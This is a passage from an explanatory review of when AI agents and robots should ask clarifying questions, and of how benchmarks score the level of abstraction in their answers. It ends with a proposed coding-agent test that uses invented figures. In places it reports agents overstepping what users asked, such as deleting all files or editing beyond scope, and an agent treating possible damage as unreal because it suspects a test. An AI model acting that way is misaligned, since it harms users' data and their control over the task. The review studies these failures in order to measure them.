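Sahay and colleagues trained a small model to do the sorting. They had no examples labelled by people, so they used past conversations, counting the relevant details in the customer's first message and checking how high the first search ranked the page that finally solved the problem. A message counted as very vague if it had few details and that page ranked low.

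The small model scored 78 out of 100 at recognising very vague product requests in an online shop, while the best prompted language model scored 24. The score, called F1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Someone whose request is open at a high level needs a broad question, but a general model that isn't trained for the task may hardly ever recognise that situation.

In longer conversations with simulated customers, asking slightly more questions improved the results. In the troubleshooting task, the new method averaged 3.10 turns and raised the chance of finding the right page among the top five results by 21.3 points. The strongest competing method, which often stopped asking too early, averaged 2.76 turns and raised it by 14.3 points. Whether the additional seven points justify an extra third of a turn depends on what happens to customers who don't find the right page. At Amazon,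 some of them end up phoning for help.

### When a kitchen robot should ask

Physical actions are harder to undo than answers, so robots are a useful test of when to ask. People already seem to adjust for this. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that clarifications make up about 4 percent of spontaneous conversation but 11 percent of exchanges in which one person carries out another's instructions.

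AmbiK is a set of 1,000 pairs of written instructions for a kitchen robot, each with a list of the objects in the room. One instruction in each pair is clear and the other is ambiguous. In one pair, the clear version tells the robot to pour coffee into a ceramic mug. The ambiguous version says only "a mug", and the room contains both a ceramic and a glass one, so the robot can't tell whether the user wants a particular mug or would accept either.

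Ivanova and colleagues sort the ambiguous instructions by what the robot should do about them:

- *Preferences* (42 percent) covers choices such as the mug, where the robot can't know what the user likes. It should always ask.
- *Common sense* (42.5 percent) covers choices with an obvious answer, such as using the toaster to toast bread. The robot should seldom ask.
- *Safety* (15.5 percent) covers choices such as which plate can go in the microwave. The robot should usually work out the answer, but an unnecessary question is more forgivable.

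They justify the second group with Grice's maxims. A person who asks for a salad expects the robot to wash the vegetables, and someone who prefers them unwashed has to say so.

The expected-loss rule leads to a similar division. The table applies it with invented numbers and a question that costs 0.3.

| Choice | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
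| Ceramic or glass mug | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Toaster or another appliance | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Which plate to microwave | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | Yes |

The robot asks about the mug because it has no idea which one the user wants, and about the plate because even a small chance of damage justifies asking. If it can reduce its doubt about the plate to 1 percent, for instance by reading the label underneath, the expected loss falls to 0.1 and it no longer needs to ask. Reading the label may be better than asking, since the user might not know which plates are safe either.

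The researchers tested five ways of deciding when to ask, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models. Three of the methods use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that narrows a list of options while keeping the right one with a chosen probability. The robot acts if only one option remains and asks if there are several. A fourth method has the model label its own plan "certain" or "uncertain", and the fifth never asks.

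All five did badly. The robots typically asked about everything or about nothing, whatever the type of ambiguity. When the choice among objects depended on the user's preferences, the conformal methods kept the right list of options less than 20 percent of the time. In most cases, asking the model whether it was certain produced more accurate options than the statistical methods did. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the lack of questions partly to overconfidence, because the models scored their first choice so far above the rest that only one option was kept.

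These models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better. But a better model wouldn't remove one limitation of the conformal methods. In their basic form, they account for how likely each option is but not for how much harm a mistake would do. In the header example, the three readings have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A simplified version of the method keeps the most likely readings until their probabilities add up to at least 90 percent. All three remain, so the agent asks, even if any mistake would take one click to undo. With a target of 50 percent, only the block remains, so the agent deletes it, even if deleting too much would be a disaster. Ivanova and colleagues mention a later version by other researchers that takes risk into account.

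KnowNo, one of the conformal methods, had looked better in earlier work. When the researchers repeated its original test with GPT-3.5, it succeeded in 79 percent of the tasks but asked for help in 80 percent of them. The tasks were simple, with a single step and only three or four objects in view, so this result is weak support for the method unless answering its questions takes users almost no effort.

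AmbiK probably overstates how often a robot should ask. In the dataset, every ambiguous instruction has one intended reading, so a person who says "a mug" always has a particular kind in mind. Many people who say this would be happy with any mug. They intend the level "mug", and a question wastes their time. The dataset also gives the robot no memory of earlier requests, but a robot that has served the same person coffee every morning for a month should not need to ask which mug to use.

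### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also publish rules about when their models should ask questions. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises an earlier version, which contained the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." This was a guideline, the weakest type of rule in the document, which the context of a conversation can override without the user saying so.

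In a list of risks in the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. This is a too-broad error, since the user presumably wanted the files sorted or a few of them removed. To avoid it, the assistant should consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask questions as appropriate. This is close to the expected-loss rule, because an action is sensitive in this sense if it would be a serious mistake under another plausible reading, as removing the block is when too-broad errors have a loss of 10.

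OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version includes a section on using context, such as earlier conversations and stored memories, to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

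According to Mowshowitz's (2026) comparison of the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous question if it can. It should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and it should check with users when they might regret a request on reflection. Context should inform how the model interprets a request but not override its details.

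These instructions allow most of the options in the header example. The agent can ask, or offer the safer alternative of removing only the line. "As needed" leaves open how much a question has to save before the agent should ask it.

The new text also warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails its users in situations they did not foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". If a user clearly asks an agent to remove the header from one page, and the agent predicts that they will later want all the pages to match, it may mention this but shouldn't edit the other pages.

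This still allows the agent to infer the intended level. When it estimates that "the header" means the block with probability 0.6, it is trying to work out what the user has already decided. The passage Mowshowitz quotes is about decisions the user has not made yet. If the user has never thought about the other pages, a high probability that they would agree is a good reason to suggest the wider change, but a weaker reason to make it without asking.

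The principle "Control and communicate side effects", which affects actions that are hard to undo, used to be at the highest level of the document, which neither users nor developers can override. It is now a user-level principle, so users can explicitly set it aside. Someone who says "delete whatever you need to, and don't check with me" is in effect telling the agent that they would mind being asked more than they would mind it deleting too much.

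A new rule at the highest level requires the model to treat side effects "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This stops an agent from discounting possible damage when it estimates expected loss. Suppose an agent believes there is a 90 percent chance that it is in a test where nothing it deletes is real. Without the rule, a too-broad error that would cost 10 seems to cost only 1 on average. In the header example, the apparent expected loss from removing the block would fall to 0.4, so the agent would go back to removing it without asking, even if a question cost only 0.5. If the agent is wrong about the test, the real expected loss is 2.2.

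Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the difference has grown with the new version. A rule works well when its writers can describe the case in advance, as with checking before deleting a folder. Working out whether "the header" means a line or a block in an unfamiliar project mostly takes judgment, which a description of good character may convey better than a list of cases.

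Examples could help with either form if they were hard enough. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec because the considerations in them all support the same answer, so they don't show the model what to do when considerations conflict. The older desktop example has the same weakness, since almost nobody who asks for a tidy desktop wants to lose every file. In a more useful example, the most likely reading would also be the most damaging if wrong, and asking a question would inconvenience the user.

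Published rules describe what a developer is aiming for, and its models may fall short. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in everyday use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

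## How to measure whether a system picks the right level

Most tests compare each answer with a single reference answer, which works badly for levels of abstraction. If the reference for a photograph is "Dalmatian", an exact comparison marks both "dog" and "cat" as wrong. It also marks "ear" as wrong, even if the user was pointing at the ear. So the score doesn't show whether the system failed to recognise the animal or chose a different level from the person who wrote the label.

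A model's score can depend heavily on the labels used to grade it. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) graded free-form answers about 31,250 ImageNet pictures with the original labels and with new ones. The new labels raised LLaVA-OV's score from 62.0 to 70.6 percent and PaliGemma 2's from 37.1 to 47.9 percent. Some of the rise may come from correcting plain mistakes in the old labels rather than from disagreement about levels.

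*On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* found a similar problem when it tested 13 models on 10 collections of images. The researchers had another program list everything in each picture, then compared the list with answers they had counted as wrong. Between 30 and 60 percent of these answers, depending on the model, closely matched something in the picture. For example, a model might answer "bed" when the label was "bedroom".

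### Several annotators

One remedy is to collect answers from several people and accept any of them. The benchmark for the segmentation model SAM 3 does this. For its most carefully labelled images, three annotators independently outlined every object matching each phrase, without seeing SAM 3's output.

Carion and colleagues measured agreement among these annotators in two ways. The best-match method takes the two annotations that agree most closely for each phrase. The random-pair method takes two at random, and the researchers reported the median of a thousand draws. The combined score, out of 100, multiplies agreement on the outlines by agreement on whether the picture contains the thing.

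| Agreement between annotators | Best match | Random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Images, combined score | 76.2 | 55.5 |
| Images, outlines only (out of 100) | 77.0 | 63.4 |
| Images, whether the thing is there (out of 1) | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Web videos, combined score | 85.1 | 75.9 |
| Smart-glasses videos, combined score | 73.5 | 53.4 |

For images, the gap is about 21 points. Two trained annotators given the same phrase and picture often outline different things, so a model that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. Some disagreements are about level, such as whether "mirror" includes the frame. Others are about exact borders, how many objects to count in a heap of broccoli, or whether a vehicle is a Jeep. Carion and colleagues don't report how much each kind contributes. Picking the best of three pairs would raise the score even if the annotators differed only through carelessness,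 so the gap is an upper limit on real differences in interpretation.

The scoring method also affects how a model compares with people. SAM 3 scored 54.1 on this benchmark, or 74 percent of people's best-match score, which was 72.8 on the full set of images. Comparing it with people's random-pair score of 55.5 would unfairly make it look almost as good as a person, because SAM 3 was scored against whichever of the three annotations it matched best, while each person in a random pair had only one to match.

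Accepting any annotator's answer rewards a system for choosing a level that somebody might have meant. If annotators disagreed about whether "the mirror" includes its frame, a system that chose between the two readings at random would get full marks, although it would often be wrong for a particular user. Three annotators can also all miss a reading. If one person in five would interpret a phrase in a certain way, the chance that none of the three does so is 0.8³, or 51 percent.

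More forgiving scoring can hide the errors that matter to users. Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, asked three experts to mark the regions that make a photograph's composition "horizontal", "diagonal" and so on. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, two experts' masks scored 0.743 on average. One expert's mask scored 0.867 against the other two combined, after the researchers inverted masks that matched better when inverted. Inverting helps when one expert marks the sky and another marks the ground below the same horizon, since both have noticed the same line. But an image editor that selected the sky for someone who wanted the ground would have failed completely.

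### Picking the best of many outputs

A test can also accept several outputs from the system and count only the best one. This gives an oracle score, like the one for SAM's three masks.

The score rises with the number of outputs even if the system gets no better. Suppose each guess has an independent 20 percent chance of being right. The chance that at least one of *n* guesses is right is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

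which is 20 percent for one guess, 49 percent for three and 89 percent for ten. A user who has to pick from ten guesses without knowing the answer is no better off than before, unless the right one is easy to recognise.

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Queries Knew More Than We Thought*, measured how much of an oracle's advantage a real system can keep. SAM 3 computes many candidate masks for each phrase and discards most of them. Across eight collections, the masks it kept overlapped the labels by 52.3 percent on average. An oracle then used the labels to make one change with the discarded candidates, such as adding a mask or swapping one in, which raised the overlap by 19.8 points.

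The researchers also trained a small program, HYDRA, to make such changes without seeing the labels. It gained 9.4 points, a little under half of the oracle's gain. On ADE-847, a collection with many rare parts and types of scenery, it recovered only 8.7 of 26.8 points. SAM 3's own confidence scores poorly predicted which masks were good, so choosing the most confident mask would not have closed the gap.

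HYDRA left SAM 3's output unchanged 77 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the safeguard that made it cautious, the average gain rose slightly, to 10.4 points, but the share of harmful changes rose from 0.3 to 15.5 percent. An oracle's score also differs from what users would get because an oracle never makes a harmful change. The labels in these collections don't record what a user wanted, so even the 9.4-point gain reflects better masks, not a better choice of level.

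Scores based on the best of several answers also need caution. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, identify flowers, food and pets in pictures. It was wrong for 15.4 percent of the pictures when it answered once, but for only 1.6 percent when the researchers took the best of 64 answers. They conclude that the model has more knowledge than its answers usually show. That is probably true, but they ranked a vague answer, or even a refusal, above a wrong one. A single "flower" among the 64 answers was therefore enough to avoid an error on a picture of a flower, and some of the specific answers must have been lucky guesses.

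A fairer comparison gives every system the same number of outputs and reports the score for its first choice next to the oracle score, which is the score for its best output. If people will choose among the outputs in practice, the test should score the ones they pick.

### Partial credit in a taxonomy

A test can give partial credit to close answers instead of accepting more answers as correct. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues do this with hierarchical precision and recall, which compare paths through a taxonomy. Each path runs from the broadest category to either the answer or the label, including both ends.

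hierarchical precision = categories on both paths / categories on the answer's path

hierarchical recall = categories on both paths / categories on the label's path

Precision falls when the answer contains something the label doesn't support, and recall falls when the answer leaves out part of the label. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

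Suppose the taxonomy runs from "animal" to "bird" to "penguin" to "emperor penguin", and the label is "penguin". The label's path has three categories. The path for "bird" has two, and both are on the label's path, so precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/3. The path for "emperor penguin" has four categories, three of them on the label's path, so precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/3.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | Combined |
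|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "Bird" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| "Penguin" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Emperor penguin" | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| "Eagle" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Precision and recall together show whether an answer was too general or too specific. If the right answer is "penguin", "bird" loses recall and "emperor penguin" loses precision. The combined score doesn't show this difference, and it can also rank a false answer above a true one. "Eagle" is wrong but scores higher than "animal" because it shares more of the path to "penguin".

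Each measure is also easy to game when used alone. A system that calls every creature "animal" has perfect precision. A system that always guesses a species might answer "emperor penguin" for a bird labelled "penguin", and it would get perfect recall even if the bird were a king penguin. If the bird is an emperor penguin, the answer is correct but still loses precision because it is more specific than the label. Labels at the most specific level, which Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used, largely avoid this last problem.

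The researchers compared eight models on 6,000 photographs of plants and animals. LLaVA came last when only an exact match with the label counted, but it had high precision and a strong combined score because its answers were usually right, though vague. GPT-4 came first on most measures but not on precision, because it gave more specific answers and made more mistakes. An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown this difference.

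Developers can also use the measures to choose how cautious a model should be. In a small demonstration, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues wanted a bird classifier to give less specific answers when it was unsure. They had ChatGPT rewrite the classifier's instructions 30 times, using the precision and recall of earlier versions as feedback. Tuning for precision helped, whereas tuning for exact matches doesn't reward a model for answering "bird" instead of guessing the species.

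The scores depend on the taxonomy as well as the answers. If someone adds "seabird" between "bird" and "penguin", the recall of the answer "bird" drops from 0.67 to 0.5. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues acknowledge that even expert taxonomies are more finely divided in some places than others, and suggest that experts could weight the steps. A program also has to place each free-form answer in the taxonomy. The best method they tried put only 47 percent of 416 answers in exactly the right place, although most of the others were close.

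### Generic, specific, right and wrong

*On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* evaluates answers without a taxonomy. A language model judges whether an answer fits the label, and a second program measures how similar the two are in meaning. The two results sort answers into four groups, shown here with the kind of answer each is meant to catch.

| | Specific | Generic |
|---|---|---|
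| **Right** | "Pug" for a pug | "Dog" for a pug |
| **Wrong** | "Pug" for a Pomeranian | "Sofa" for a Dalmatian |

The last group is oddly named, since "sofa" isn't generic. The program puts "sofa" there because it uses similarity to the label as a proxy for specificity, with a cut-off of 0.6 that the researchers describe as arbitrary. Similarity can also favor a wrong answer over a right one. For a picture of a caprese salad, "creamy sauce" scored as more similar to the label than "food".

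Still, the four groups show how prompts affect the level of the answers. Telling models to "Be generic" increased the share of right but generic answers by 9.1 points, mostly by reducing the share of right and specific ones. Telling them to "Be specific", which leaves the intended level unclear, increased both kinds of wrong answer. Naming the subject makes the level clear, and it worked better. When the question was "What type of flower is in this image?", or the equivalent for food, cars and so on, an average of 12.5 percent of generic answers became specific.

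Angheben and colleagues use a finer scale with six steps: wrong, refusal, generic, less specific, specific and more specific. Their training experiments show that the amount of partial credit affects a model's answers. When they rewarded a model only for answers at least as specific as the label, 21.5 percent of its answers to later test questions were wrong. When they also gave 0.75 for a slightly broader answer and 0.5 for a generic one, 12.6 percent were wrong, and slightly more were generic than under the first reward. If developers train or choose models by such a score, the partial credit they assign therefore affects how vague those models will be.

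### Correct is not the same as intended

This partial credit measures how much of the truth about a picture an answer contains, not whether the user wanted that much. "Emperor penguin" gets the same score whether the user is a birdwatcher or a parent who needs an animal for the P page of an alphabet book. Someone who only wants to know whether the dark shape on the ice is a bird or a seal doesn't need the species, but the answer "bird" always loses recall.

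Parts are a bigger problem. If a test put "beak" below "penguin" in the same tree, as if a beak were a kind of penguin, the formula would give "penguin" perfect precision when the user was pointing at the beak. Parts and kinds therefore need separate scores.

*Granuscore* (2026) measures the level on its own by scoring how fine or coarse a sentence's wording is, without needing a reference answer. The paper reports that these scores differ consistently between questions, reference answers and the answers of six language models. A test could compare an answer's score with the score of what the user wanted. But "the beak" and "an emperor penguin" might both count as finer than "a penguin", so the score can't show which of them the user meant. The test also needs a record of the user's intention.

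### A proposed test

The design proposed below combines parts of the tests above. The example is a coding agent asked to "remove the header", but the same steps would work for questions about pictures.

Each request appears with the same wording in four contexts. Three of them point to a particular level of abstraction, and the fourth leaves it open.

| Context | What the user most likely means |
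|---|---|
| Earlier, the user called the line of text at the top "the header" and asked for a larger font | The line of text |
| The user is preparing this page for printing and doesn't want the logo or menu on paper | The whole block on this page |
| The whole site will appear inside an app that has its own logo and menu | The headers on every page |
| The user has said nothing else | Open |

Because the request's wording never changes, an agent that always picks the same level gets only one of the first three contexts right. The contexts should give reasons for a level without naming it, because an agent that reads "on this page only" doesn't have to infer the level. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents go beyond what users have allowed, warns that writing the permitted scope into the prompt turns the task into matching text.

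Several people who don't know the intended level should then read each context and judge which level is meant. If nine out of ten agree, the context fixes the level, and if they split, the context leaves it open. This is better than having the annotators supply the right answers, because their disagreement shows which contexts are ambiguous.

Before writing a request, the user marks on a screenshot exactly what should disappear. They can also say that several results would be fine, or that they haven't decided. The intention has to be recorded first because people may change their story after seeing what the agent did. Testers can gather requests from many people with different goals and keep the wordings that people use for more than one level. The test should report undecided users separately, since no level is right or wrong for them.

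**Count four things separately.**

- Too-narrow errors, judged against the marked screenshot.
- Too-broad errors, judged in the same way.
- Needless questions, which the agent asks although the context fixed the level or the person would have accepted any of the results.
- Missed questions, where the agent committed although the level was open, even if its guess turned out to be right.

An overall error rate could hide cases where the system reads a request too broadly, which can do the most damage. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports that agents went beyond the request in 10.2 percent of the problems, and that about two thirds of those cases involved too wide a scope. If the cases with too wide a scope doubled, the total number of problems would rise by only about 7 percent.

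The counts of missed and needless questions also have to be read together, since an agent can bring the first to zero by always asking and the second to zero by never asking. *When and What to Ask* (2026) similarly reports both the share of vague tasks on which a model asks and the share of clear tasks on which it answers directly. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, also checks whether an agent repeats a question or asks for something the task already states. If a model does the sorting, as in Su and Cardie's study, people should check a sample of its labels.

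### One total, with prices

To compare agents, the test also needs a total that includes the user's time. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that help people with a series of tasks, has a simple one:

utility = sum of the assistance scores for all steps / (number of steps + number of questions)

If a robot scores 0.8 on each of ten steps without asking any questions, its utility is 0.8. If it asks two questions, it has to average 0.96 per step to do as well, because 9.6 / 12 = 0.8. The penalty for each question is the same whether a mistake would break a plate or leave a cup in the wrong spot.

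*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) treats the number of turns, the cost of the conversation and the penalties for poor questions separately. The cost depends mainly on how much text the assistant produces. That is a reasonable measure of computing costs, but it can miss the burden on the user, since a ten-word question can interrupt someone more than a long answer they can skim.

The proposed test would therefore set separate charges, in the spirit of the expected-loss rule:

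total = too-narrow errors × their charge + too-broad errors × their charge + turns × their charge + extra readings × their charge

A turn is any point where the user has to reply, and an extra reading is any result after the first that the user has to look at. Needless and missed questions help explain the total but aren't added to it, because their effects are already counted as turns and errors.

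The invented results below show how this would work. Each policy handles the same 100 requests. In 60 of them, the context determines the level, with 20 requests each for the line, the block and every page. In the other 40, the context leaves the level open, and 10 people want the line removed, 20 want the block removed and 10 want every header removed.

| Policy | Too narrow | Too broad | Needless questions | Missed questions | Turns | Extra readings |
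|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: always removes the block | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Infers the level from context | 13 | 13 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Infers, but asks when the level seems open | 5 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 40 | 0 |
| Shows three previews every time | 1 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

If the agent shows three previews, the user's choice counts as a turn, and the previews count as right only if the user picks the intended result. Counting them as right whenever the intended result is among the three would give the agent an oracle score, which assumes the user always picks correctly.

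The next table applies four sets of charges. A too-narrow error always costs 1, and the lowest total in each column is best.

| | Easy undo, busy user | Ordinary edit | Live site | Live site, screen reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Too-broad error* | *1* | *2* | *10* | *10* |
| *Turn* | *0.5* | *0.3* | *0.3* | *0.3* |
| *Extra reading* | *0.1* | *0.05* | *0.05* | *0.2* |
| Default | 60 | 90 | 330 | 330 |
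| Infer | **26** | 39 | 143 | 143 |
| Ask | 30 | **27** | 67 | **67** |
| Several readings | 72 | 43 | **51** | 81 |

Inferring the intended level works best when mistakes do little harm and the user is busy, while asking works best for ordinary edits. On a live site, where customers see every mistake, previews are worth the time they take unless the user has to listen to each one through a screen reader. The agents behave identically in every column, so if a benchmark published only one of these totals, its ranking would depend as much on the penalties it chose as on the agents.

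Publishing the counts solves this, because anyone can then apply their own penalties and work out where the ranking of two policies flips. The asking agent makes 8 fewer errors of each kind than the inferring agent but needs 40 turns to do it. If each error has a penalty of 1, asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty per turn is less than 16 / 40, or 0.4. If the penalty for a too-broad error is 10 and the other kind stays at 1, that limit rises to 2.2.

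Testers can also use the counts to spot an agent that scores well by doing too little. An agent that always removed only the line of text would be too narrow for 70 of the 100 people but never too broad, so its total penalty on the live site would be 70, almost as good as the asking agent's 67. If users would lose patience with such an agent, testers can raise the penalty for too-narrow errors.

The default never wins in these examples because the test deliberately gives each level an equal share of the fixed contexts. Everyday requests may be much more uniform. If 96 of every 100 users wanted the block gone, the default would make 4 errors, while an agent that misjudged the context one time in ten would make 10. Testers should therefore use the balanced set to test whether an agent can infer the level, and weight the contexts by how often they occur to estimate how well it would serve real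 users.

Measuring rare errors also requires large samples. An agent that makes 5 too-broad errors in 100 requests could have a true error rate from about 2 to 11 percent, so 100 requests are too few to distinguish it reliably from an agent that makes 3.
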